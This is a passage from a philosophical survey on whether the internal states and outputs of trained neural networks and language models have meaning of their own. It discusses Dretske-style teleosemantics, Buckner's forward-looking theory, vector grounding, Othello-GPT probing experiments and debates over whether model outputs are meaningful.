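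The robot that learned to push a panel when a lamp was lit would fail this test. Its pushes recharge the battery at once and don't affect whether the lamp lights next, so it has nothing instrumental to learn. Butlin says much the same about "bandit" problems, in which a system only has to find out which of several options gives the most reward. Dretske's rat can pass because rats also learn to do one thing to get the chance to do another. But Dretske doesn't mention this ability when he describes the rat and the light, so Butlin has added a substantial requirement.

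Butlin's conclusion is about agency, not content. He says the paper is not concerned with representations, and he accepts that training gives parts of AlexNet functions. His argument is therefore compatible with the panda pattern representing pandas, even though AlexNet never acts. To conclude that AlexNet's states mean nothing because it is not an agent, we would need the further premise that only agents have meaningful states. Cohen and his colleagues came close to that premise when they refused to call their robot's clusters meaningful until the robot used them to decide what to do. Butlin's argument doesn't support it, and he also accepts Dretske's learning requirement without fully defending it against Dennett.

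In later slides, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin starts from the idea that pleasant and unpleasant experiences represent things as good or bad, and asks what features a state needs to represent things this way. Learning from rewards isn't enough, since the number that trains a network needn't represent anything to the network as good.

### Content as the target of correction

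Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, also starts from Dretske but thinks that looking to the past is the wrong way to determine what a state is about. Like earlier critics, he finds that Dretske either demands an unrealistically perfect correlation or, as with the bird and the monarch butterflies, leaves too many candidates for what a state is about. Buckner proposes that a state is about whatever the system's own error correction would most likely lead it to indicate better.

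The learner Buckner has in mind predicts its own next input. Suppose an animal sees a plastic decoy and its state for ducks becomes active. From past learning, it expects quacking and feathers. When no quacking comes, the mismatch changes its weights, so that quacking may count for more in future and a duck-like outline for less. Nobody has to tell the animal that the object was a decoy. Over many corrections, the state responds more reliably to ducks. On Buckner's theory, the state was already about ducks when decoys could still activate it.

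Prediction alone might lead a system to memorize every detail. Buckner's main example, a model of the hippocampus by Gluck and Myers, avoids this because its middle layer has fewer nodes than its input. The network has to group inputs that predict the same outcomes and separate those that predict different ones. Buckner expects the resulting groupings to match stable clusters of features in the world, which for simple animals will mostly be natural kinds.

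Buckner's theory naturally describes some ordinary mistakes. When his three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past responses don't show that her concept excluded tigers. But she was likely to learn the difference, and learning it would make her concept fit cats better. So Buckner says she was thinking of cats all along and was wrong about the tiger.

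Buckner also applies his theory to an experiment he ran with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber. Ravens hide food differently when a rival is watching, but they might be responding to the rival's gaze without representing that it can see them. The researchers let ravens use a peephole to spy on a person hiding food. The ravens then hid food themselves while the window to the next room was covered, a peephole was open and a loudspeaker played the sounds of other ravens. They behaved as they did when another raven was watching through the window, although no gaze was visible. The result shows that the ravens could connect a new cue with being seen. Buckner also claims that their state was about seeing even before they encountered the peephole. That claim depends on his theory, and he acknowledges that some skeptics remain unconvinced about what ravens represent.

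Shea rejects a forward-looking account of functions for two reasons. Almost any outcome would be useful in some possible future, so a system would have too many functions. And a future benefit can't explain why the system behaves as it does now. Buckner's theory partly avoids the first problem because it is limited to the most likely corrections in the learner's actual environment. On the second, he points out that the system detects each error by comparing its present prediction with its present input, so nothing in the future has to act on it. This explains how the correction works, but the cats the child had already met seem more relevant to why she said "kitty" than what she would learn later.

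### When the weights stop changing

Butlin holds that a reinforcement learner that can no longer learn is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. Dretske's and Shea's accounts similarly imply that its states keep their content after training stops, because the states got their functions from the system's history.

Freezing matters much more on Buckner's theory. He holds that a state is about what error correction would bring it to indicate better "if it is revised at all". His treatment of frogs suggests that this last clause does not protect frozen networks, even though we can ask what would happen if training resumed. A frog that snaps at pellets as if they were flies will, as far as anyone knows, never learn to stop, so Buckner denies that its state has the more demanding content *fly*, though it may have a simpler one, such as *small, dark, moving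 speck*. He says that if an agent can't improve even when it has plenty of evidence of its errors, we should not credit it with content that goes beyond its best discriminations. A frozen network that takes tigers for cats will keep making that mistake, so the same reasoning seems to apply to it.

Unlike a frog, a frozen network can have its training restarted by an engineer. But then the correction depends on which data the engineer chooses. Photographs from homes might push the network's state toward cats alone, while photographs from a zoo might push it toward the whole cat family. On Buckner's account, an animal's environment settles which way its states would develop, but a frozen network's environment can't do this because nothing that happens there changes the weights.

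If frozen networks do belong with the frog, flipping a switch can change what a network's states are about. At midnight an engineer turns off learning. The weights are the same at one minute past, and the network gives the same answer to every picture, but a state that was about cats is now only about things that look a certain way. This is hard to accept. A person who suddenly lost the ability to learn anything new would presumably still be thinking about cats the next morning. (Buckner might reply that people have many systems that correct errors, and that an injury is unlikely to stop all of them.)

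The historical accounts therefore give a better answer about the moment a detector is frozen, but a less satisfying one about what happens later. Suppose a country repaints all its stop signs blue and the frozen detector ignores them. If the detector's history made its states about stop signs, it is now wrong at every junction by a standard that comes entirely from the past, and nothing in it will ever register or respond to the error. Buckner is right that the detector lacks something, but this may be the ability to respond to its mistakes rather than the ability to make them.

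### Meaning for the people who use the system

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) approach the subject from the user's point of view. In their example, a bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. She asks why that number is an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her the weights and every step of the calculation, but this doesn't answer her question. Cappelen and Dever think the answer lies outside the network, in its training and its connections with people and things. They adapt theories of how human words get their meaning, removing the parts that apply only to humans.

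Besides referring to Lucie and to the property of being high risk, SmartCredit has to predicate that property of her, that is, represent her as high risk. Cappelen and Dever illustrate predication with wasps that learned to fly toward the smell of TNT because their trainers laced it with sugar. The philosopher Peter Hanks counts the flight itself as a way of classing an object with things that have that smell. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an inner event is an act of predication because its function is to produce judgments that guide action.

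Cappelen and Dever then consider three possible sources of a machine's functions, without choosing among them. The functions might come from the designers' intentions, which would make SmartCredit like a thermostat. They might depend on whatever counts as survival for an AI system, which would make SmartCredit more like the wasp. Or they might belong to the people and the machine together. The choice matters a great deal to whether the machine's meaning is derived, but Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the kind of function that would give interpreters the most knowledge.

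Cappelen and Dever apply the same principle to reference. Suppose a program receives economic data about the whole United States but gradually comes to rely on the data from California. Its report that the economy is doing well might then refer to either economy. They think the answer can depend on whether its users care more about precise or general knowledge. This resembles the coin detector in Panama, whose mistakes changed with its owners' purposes. Their theory may well explain what Lucie's score means, but it gives little support to the idea that the meaning is SmartCredit's own. They don't claim to have refuted a skeptic who calls all such descriptions loose talk.

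Another of their examples fits the idea of original meaning better. A programmer trains a network to predict which borrowers will default, then retrains it to minimize the money lost, so its approval now means that a loan is safe from *costly* default. Finally, the programmer uses the bank's overall financial health as the feedback. The network does very well, but the programmer no longer knows which features of an application it responds to. If it responds to a pattern that nobody had thought of, it can't have inherited a thought about that pattern from anyone. It resembles the miswired robot with the radiator in this respect.

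### A stop sign with tape on it

The differences between the four accounts are easier to see in a single case. Cappelen and Dever describe a network that learned from labeled photographs to blink a light when a picture shows a stop sign. They point out that tiny changes to an image, such as a few bits of colored tape on the object, can make a network fail on something people still recognize easily. Suppose engineers have frozen the detector and the light doesn't blink at a taped stop sign. The table applies each account to this case.

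| Account | What a blink is about | Whether the missing blink is an error | What freezing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shea | Probably stop signs, which explain why training kept these weights | Yes | Nothing at first |
| Butlin | No verdict | A failure of function, but not of an agent pursuing a goal | Nothing, since the detector was never an agent |
| Buckner | At most, things with a certain look | Probably not | It removes any chance of improvement |
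| Cappelen and Dever | Stop signs, if users learn most by reading it that way | Yes, on that reading | Nothing, unless its use changes |

Buckner has another reason for his verdict besides the freezing. He sets aside networks that learn from labels because a person or "oracle" has to supply the right answers. Fodor had raised a similar objection to the teacher in Dretske's bird lessons.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that the detector must be responding to some complicated property of images, which they call S and which nobody may be able to describe. Nearly all the stop signs in training had S, but the taped sign lacks it, so perhaps the detector was only ever an S detector and has made no mistake. They use this possibility against people who would treat the blink as reliable evidence of a stop sign without giving the blink any content.

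Shea's approach gives a reason to say that the detector represents stop signs rather than S. The people who labeled the photographs were looking for stop signs and had never heard of S. The weights came to respond to S because S correlated with stop signs, so stop signs explain the training in a way that S does not. The same reasoning implies that a bird that avoids a harmless butterfly has made a mistake. It has the same weakness here, because the detector can still only distinguish whether S is present.

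The detector's blink might instead mean "the labelers would call this a stop sign", a reading that is harder to rule out. Even when the labels are accurate, training directly rewards agreement with the labelers. If they had carelessly marked every red octagonal advertisement as a stop sign too, training would have strengthened blinking at advertisements, and the detector would be doing what it was trained to do but not what its designers wanted. This reading would not apply to a car that learned where to stop from its own near misses at junctions, because it would have no labelers to agree with.

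## 2023–2026: Language models

The stop-sign detector learned from photographs of real stop signs, whereas a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, typically starts with only text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adjusts every vector according to the tokens before it, so that "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings". From the last vector, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A model trained only on text has had no direct contact with rivers, so it isn't obvious how any of its vectors could be about one.

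### What each stage of training rewards

According to theories like Dretske's and Shea's, what a state is about depends on why training kept the weights that produce and use it. Engineers usually train a language model in stages that reward different things.

In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty. The penalty does not directly depend on whether the text is true. Suppose that people who write "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is" continue with "visible" nine times out of ten and "invisible" once. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average penalty of about 0.33. A model that reverses the two numbers, in line with the facts, has an average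 penalty of about 2.08, so pre-training would push it toward the myth.

Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers or say which of two they prefer, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Whether this corrects or reinforces the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon depends on whether the raters believe it.

Engineers also train models on tasks whose results a machine can check. The model might write a program that a computer runs against a set of tests, or solve a mathematical problem with a known answer. The reward then depends on whether the result passes the check, so no person has to approve of the answer or read it.

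### The vector grounding argument

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two castaways on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so even if its messages about coconuts make sense to the castaways, they don't seem to mean anything to the octopus. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when someone asked a new practical question, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often give sensible answers to questions like that, but it is still doubtful whether the words mean anything to the models.

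In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a language model's states can be about things outside language, even if no one interprets them. They name the problem after Harnad's symbol grounding problem. They argue that the states can be about such things, but they don't claim that models understand language or have minds.

Harnad proposed connecting words with what a system senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this only connects one kind of inner state with another. They imagine a device that records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime, and a model that learns to predict the next stretch of such recordings. The model would link "dog" to barking, fur and the movements of throwing a stick. But it would still be learning from records of other people's encounters with dogs. We could ask what makes its images about dogs, just as we ask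 what makes the word about them. They conclude that the connection that matters is referential grounding, which links an internal state to the thing in the world it stands for.

The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for such a connection:

1. The state stands in an appropriate causal and informational relation to the thing.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

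The paper argues that language models can meet both conditions without a camera or a body.

A language model is causally linked to uranium through the chemists who studied it and whose writing shaped the model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never encountered enriched uranium either, yet they can think about it because of what others have told them. The form of language also reflects the world. For example, people usually report events in the order they happened, as Caesar did in "Veni, vidi, vici".

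This shows that an indirect link is enough to meet the first condition. But a printed encyclopedia also meets it, because it carries information about uranium that came from chemists, and its meaning is still derived. Most of the argument therefore depends on the second condition.

Their main argument for the second condition concerns human feedback. Raters are supposed to reward factual accuracy, which depends on the world. If training keeps a state because it helps the model give true answers about uranium, then carrying information about uranium becomes the state's function. The model can still make things up, since a state sometimes fails to perform its function.

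Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that rating is a "relatively marginal procedure". Models already have most of their impressive abilities after pre-training, so it would be odd if a little extra training determined whether they mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is doesn't settle whether it has states that are about something. Many simple animals have such states, and a complicated system could do remarkable things without them.

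That reply is right, but a different worry about timing remains, because pre-training produces most of a model's states before anyone rates an answer. A similar problem arose for the small robot whose engineer typed in its weight. Fading weights helped to solve it there, but a language model's weights don't normally fade. If ratings leave a state unchanged, they explain its presence only in the weak sense that they would have changed it if it had led to bad answers. The argument works better for states that the ratings strengthened or connected to new outputs.

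### Whether predicting text is enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes give a model's states the right function. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation. For example, a village of ten houses, each red or white, can be colored in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. If people could describe each arrangement in a million ways, a model that memorized every description would need about a billion entries. A model with ten states, one for the color of each house, and some general rules about how people describe houses would need far less storage. Pressure to predict well with limited resources therefore favors states that track the houses.

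Coelho Mollo and Millière think the prompt can do something similar without changing the weights. When researchers showed a model a few color names with the numerical codes that screens use for them, it produced roughly correct codes for other colors. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the examples set up a temporary task and that the model selects activity that suits it. This is further from anything Dretske described because, although the examples affect which states become active, the feedback that made the model able to use the examples came earlier, during pre-training.

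On their view, meaning depends on history, so two models with the same weights can differ in meaning. In a case they call Swamp LLM, an untrained model starts, by coincidence, with exactly the weights of a trained one. They say its states are about nothing, and its outputs are correct or incorrect only by its readers' standards. A little training would begin to change that. They also imagine a model that has only been pre-trained but happens to have the same weights as one that was also trained on human feedback. It would have whatever content pre-training can provide, but would lack the content that the other model got from its raters.

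These verdicts resemble Dretske's on robots with identical weights, and they raise the question about copied weights again, because companies run many copies of a trained model. A copy doesn't get its weights by chance, so Coelho Mollo and Millière's reason for excluding Swamp LLM doesn't apply to copies. A theory that requires each system to learn from its own experience would exclude them, which would imply that people who chat with a model are usually dealing with a machine whose states have no meaning of their own.

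### A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) rely more on what researchers have found inside models. They argue that language models satisfy the main condition of each of several theories of representation. Their central example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict moves in the board game Othello.

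The training data consisted of lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", without the rules or any description of the board. The model learned to give legal moves a high probability, although there are far too many possible games to memorize. The researchers then trained probes, small separate networks that use the model's internal activity to predict whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time, or about one square per board.

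A successful probe doesn't prove that the model represents the board. The model's activity might store only the list of moves, while the probe learns enough about Othello to work out the position from them. So the researchers also changed the activity directly, to approximate what it would be if a particular disc had the other color. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal sequence of moves could reach that position.

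Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the model's activity distinguishes "mine", "yours" and "empty" rather than black and white. A black disc is "mine" when it is black's turn and "yours" when it is white's. Nobody had built this division into the model, and the first researchers hadn't thought to look for it.

The Othello experiments come close to meeting Dretske's conditions. An internal state indicates what is on a square, it influences the output, and training kept this arrangement because the contents of the square affect which moves are legal. But Othello is an unusually favorable case because the list of moves determines the position. A state can track the position by tracking the text, whereas text about cats doesn't determine what any cat is doing. Coelho Mollo and Millière also regard games as special, because their rules are exact and success is clearly defined. They expect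 pre-training to have this effect only in limited domains.

Later experiments extended the result but did not remove that limit. The Decoder's *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models* reports that a team at the University of Copenhagen trained seven language models on Othello moves. All seven developed internal representations of the board's layout, whether or not they had first been trained on ordinary text. For *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?* (2025), Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on pictures of the board as well as lists of moves. It predicted moves better than models trained on one kind of input, and its internal representations were more robust.

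### Maps, colors and thousands of small rules

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on the activity of Llama-2, a family of text-trained models, as the models processed the names of places and events. The probes recovered a recognizable map of the world and a rough timeline of history. Other researchers found that the relations among a model's vectors for color words partly match the relations among colors as people see them.

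A matching structure can't by itself determine what the vectors are about. Rotating a color wheel by 90 degrees leaves every color with the same neighbors, so the pattern of neighbors fits both positions equally well. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that different sets of things can share a structure, and that a theory of content needs more than shared structure. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise finds that a correspondence between a model and the world is not enough, and examines what role the correspondence must play to give a state content. The paper concludes that text-based models may well represent the world, but that whether they do is an empirical question.

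*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026) traces how connections between words and experience arise inside a model and finds them mostly in the middle layers. Researchers can use this finding to choose which states to change when they test a claim about a connection's function, but the location alone doesn't establish what that function is.

The 2026 published version of Goldstein and Levinstein's paper also discusses less favorable results. One team found that models that gave good directions through a city could have an incoherent internal map of it. Another suggested that Othello-GPT chooses moves using thousands of separate rules rather than a few general principles. This may make the model less like a human player, but it matters less for content, because each rule still uses the state of the board.

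Teleosemantics requires that selection explain a state's function, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models meet this requirement too. Training keeps weights that reduce the penalty for bad predictions, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it matters that mutations are random while training moves the weights in a helpful direction. They are probably right, since the rat's learning isn't random either. Their argument shows that a language model's states can have functions, but it doesn't settle whether a particular state's function is to track cats or only to track how people use the word "cat".

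### Statistics, beliefs or the world

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning, the further training that includes human ratings, then redirects these states toward the beliefs people express in text and in their judgments of the model's outputs. On this account, the states are not about the world at either stage, but the paper also argues that a system can understand things without such states.

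The Great Wall example supports the claim about pre-training, because training rewards the model for following the text when the text and the facts disagree. The model also has to predict what astronomers write, which is usually that the Wall is invisible from space. But it can do this by distinguishing astronomers from writers of travel brochures, without having to work out which writers are right.

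Othello-GPT is harder to describe in this way. Its internal states led to suitable predictions even for boards that could never occur in a legal game, which statistics about legal games don't directly cover. A state that represents which squares are occupied explains this result much better than one that represents which moves tend to follow which. The same may be true of some states in ordinary language models. A state that tracks where Paris is could help predict sentences about trains, weather and time zones, and a long list of word frequencies would be an awkward description of its function. The paper's conclusion about pre-training is therefore plausible for many states but doubtful as a claim about all of them.

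The claim about human beliefs resembles the possibility that the stop-sign detector's blink means "the labelers would call this a stop sign". *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes a similar argument and concludes that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply the data and feedback, who can easily distort those truths.

But schoolchildren are in a similar position. A teacher who believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon will mark the correct answer wrong, yet we still take the pupils' beliefs to be about the Wall, not about the teacher's beliefs. One reason may be that accurate teachers approve of an answer because of the facts. Similarly, raters prefer the answer that uranium is a metal because chemists discovered that it is, so the fact helps explain what the model learned.

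A pupil can leave the classroom and see that a teacher was mistaken, but a model that learns only from text and ratings can't. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference between such models and living things. This dependence doesn't show that the model's states are about people's beliefs, but it means that one of our best reasons for denying this of a pupil doesn't apply to the model.

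### A connection borrowed from the raters

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, gives a longer reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article cites work from 2026.) He accepts that training is a real selection process and asks who or what does the selecting. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so frogs are trained by the world itself, in matters of survival. A language model's training selects for suitable language. Its raters are in touch with the world, but Cojocariu says the model has this connection only through them.

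Cojocariu anticipates the reply that raters check whether answers are true. He says the model receives only a number that reflects a judgment about a piece of text, and "the grounding lives in the rater." But the robot that learned to use a lamp also received only a signal that its battery had charged. To give a state a function, a reward has to depend on the world in the right way, but it doesn't have to describe the world. Cojocariu's better point is that a language model's reward depends on the world only through another system's beliefs.

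He also distinguishes a causal history from a present causal connection. When a fly leaves, the frog's fly detector stops firing, but a model's weights don't change when the things people wrote about change. He imagines settlers on Mars who bring a model trained on Earth. For them, "outside" soon suggests a deadly vacuum, while the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. The model will change only when it learns from text the settlers wrote.

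This describes a system with fixed weights well, and the detector that ignored repainted stop signs had the same defect. But it sets too high a standard for content. A woman who believes that her childhood home has a green door goes on believing it after the new owners paint the door red, so her belief is now false. Perception typically involves a constant connection with its object, but belief does not. The settlers could also tell the model about Mars in the prompt, though the model would then again depend on what people say.

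Cojocariu requires more for grounding than teleosemantics does. He thinks living creatures achieve it by experiencing things that matter to them, and that words get their reference by being coordinated with this experience. A child has met dogs before learning what to call them, whereas a model starts with the words. On this view, no evidence about the functions of a model's states could show that they are grounded. A supporter of Dretske will not accept the premise about experience, so this dispute is about what meaning is rather than about language models.

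### Whether checked tasks change the answer

Cojocariu and the ICML paper focus on training in which people's words or judgments decide what counts as success. Training on checked tasks differs in this respect. The table shows how a bad answer can still earn a reward under various kinds of feedback.

| Kind of feedback | What training rewards | How a bad answer can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | A high probability for the next token | The text contains the same mistake |
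| Human ratings | An answer that raters prefer | The raters share the mistake or don't notice it |
| Answer key | A final answer that matches the key | The key is wrong, or bad reasoning leads to the right number |
| Software tests | A program that passes when a computer runs it | The tests leave out the cases where it fails |
| Proof checker | A proof that follows formal rules | The formal statement isn't the one people meant |

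Suppose a model writes a program that averages a list of numbers by dividing their total by the length of the list. The program crashes if the list is empty, so it fails a test that uses an empty list. After many such failures, a state in the model that indicates that a list may be empty starts causing the model to add a line to handle that case. The original program failed because it crashed when a computer ran it, even if all the engineers thought it was fine.

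Learning from tests is much closer to recruitment than learning from ratings is. Pre-training may already have given the model a state that indicates the possibility of an empty list, and learning from the tests then gives that state control over what the model writes because of what it indicates. The state isn't about what people believe, since the training would have gone the same way if their beliefs had been different. Cojocariu could object that the model's survival doesn't depend on the program, but the survival of Shea's rat didn't depend on pressing its lever either, and the pressing still acquired a function.

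The case for original intentionality is weaker when a model is trained against an answer key. Someone had to write the key, so the model learns any errors in it. This training may be only a more reliable version of human rating.

Even good tests leave some doubt about what a state represents. If the tests never include a list with a million numbers, a program that is far too slow on long lists will pass. The model's states might then represent what passes the tests rather than what makes a program work. The same kind of uncertainty arises with the bird that learned to avoid butterflies, and wider tests can reduce it but not remove it.

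The more serious limit is subject matter. A model can learn something about programs by running them and about mathematics by checking proofs, but it doesn't follow that its states for cats or uranium have acquired a meaning of their own. Some states may serve several purposes. A state for emptiness, for instance, might help with both lists and cupboards. To show this, researchers would need experiments like those on Othello-GPT. They would change a state that coding tasks had shaped and check whether the model's answers about cupboards changed to match.

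Checked tasks may also affect whether a model counts as an agent. When a person rates a single answer, the model only has to learn what kind of answer people like, which resembles the bandit problems that Butlin excluded. On a checked task, a model may search files, run a program, read an error message and try again. If training rewards only the final result, opening the right file is not rewarded by itself, so the model can learn the instrumental behavior that Butlin requires.

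Robots could extend this kind of learning to physical objects such as cups and doors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that attaching a finished language model to a robot isn't enough. In SayCan, for example, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but nobody trains the model further on whether the robot succeeds, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. In their 2026 post they are more hopeful about newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language and movements together. They say that training keeps some of these systems' states because those states help to bring about a certain result in the world.

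How far that is true depends on the training. A robot that learns by copying recorded movements succeeds by matching the people who made the recordings, so the old problem remains. If the robot instead keeps trying to pick up a cup and training rewards only the attempts that work, the cup helps determine what the robot learns.

Commenting on the post, Wojciech Kryszak objected that engineers tune an ordinary industrial controller until it works well, so its states have also been selected for guiding successful behavior. In both cases, he wrote, people judge the success. Dretske would answer that the engineer tunes the controller because of what the engineer knows, as with the thermostat. The model that learned about empty lists differs from the controller because nobody had to know which of its states mattered. A controller that tuned itself from its own results would be more like the model,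 and on Dretske's theory it could have some very simple content of its own.

The post also raises the possibility that a model's states have content that doesn't match any human concept. Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" are a mild example, because people can easily understand them once they are found. A state shaped by training on thousands of software tests might track a property of programs that no programmer has a word for. Such a state couldn't have inherited its content from anyone's thoughts, but researchers would have trouble saying what the content was.

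### The words a model produces

If an ant crawling across a beach happens to leave a trail in the shape of "Nero played while Rome burned", the ant hasn't said anything about Nero. Grindrod asks whether a language model's sentences are more like that trail or like ordinary speech.

Grindrod thinks it implausible that language models have mental states that are about anything, but he argues that their words can be meaningful anyway. Most of the debate has applied theories of thought to these models, and he proposes using theories of language instead. Speakers can rely on a system of words that existed before them. According to the philosopher Gareth Evans, some people keep a name in use because they know its bearer, while others pick up the name from them. Grindrod says that a model can't belong to the first group but can still use the name meaningfully. He reaches a similar conclusion from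 Millikan's theory, on which a word's function comes from the history of its use. A model produces "Nero" because people have been using that name for centuries, whereas a trail that an ant happens to leave in the sand has no such history.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that an output has a literal meaning only if certain kinds of intentions lie behind it, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. One response is that a model's words mean whatever they mean in the wider community, since people often use words like "uranium" without being able to define them and defer to experts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this response. A person who defers to chemists presumably intends to use the word as chemists do, and it isn't clear that a model has even that intention.

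Their premise about intentions is hard to accept without qualification. A computer at a railway station puts recorded words together and announces that the 4:15 to Leeds is nine minutes late. Nobody intended to say that sentence, and the computer has no intentions, but the announcement seems meaningful and the passengers have learned something from it. The natural explanation is that the people who built the system intended it to make true announcements about trains. Wheeler similarly holds that the meaning of language models' outputs derives from design.

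Design explains less of a language model's output than of the station computer's. The station's engineers chose the words and decided when the computer should play them, whereas a model's engineers wrote no such rules and have never thought about most of the sentences it produces. But they intend people to read its output as English or some other language, and that may be enough to give the words their usual meanings.

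If a model's words have their usual meanings, its output has derived meaning, as a printed sentence does. This could be true whether or not the model's inner states have content. But the usual meanings don't always determine what a sentence says. When a person writes "I walked to the bank", what the writer had in mind settles whether it was a riverbank or a place to get money. A model that produces the same sentence in a story also has different vectors for the two senses. If those vectors have content, they could settle what the model's sentence means in much the same way. If they don't, an ambiguous sentence from the model means only what its readers take it to mean.
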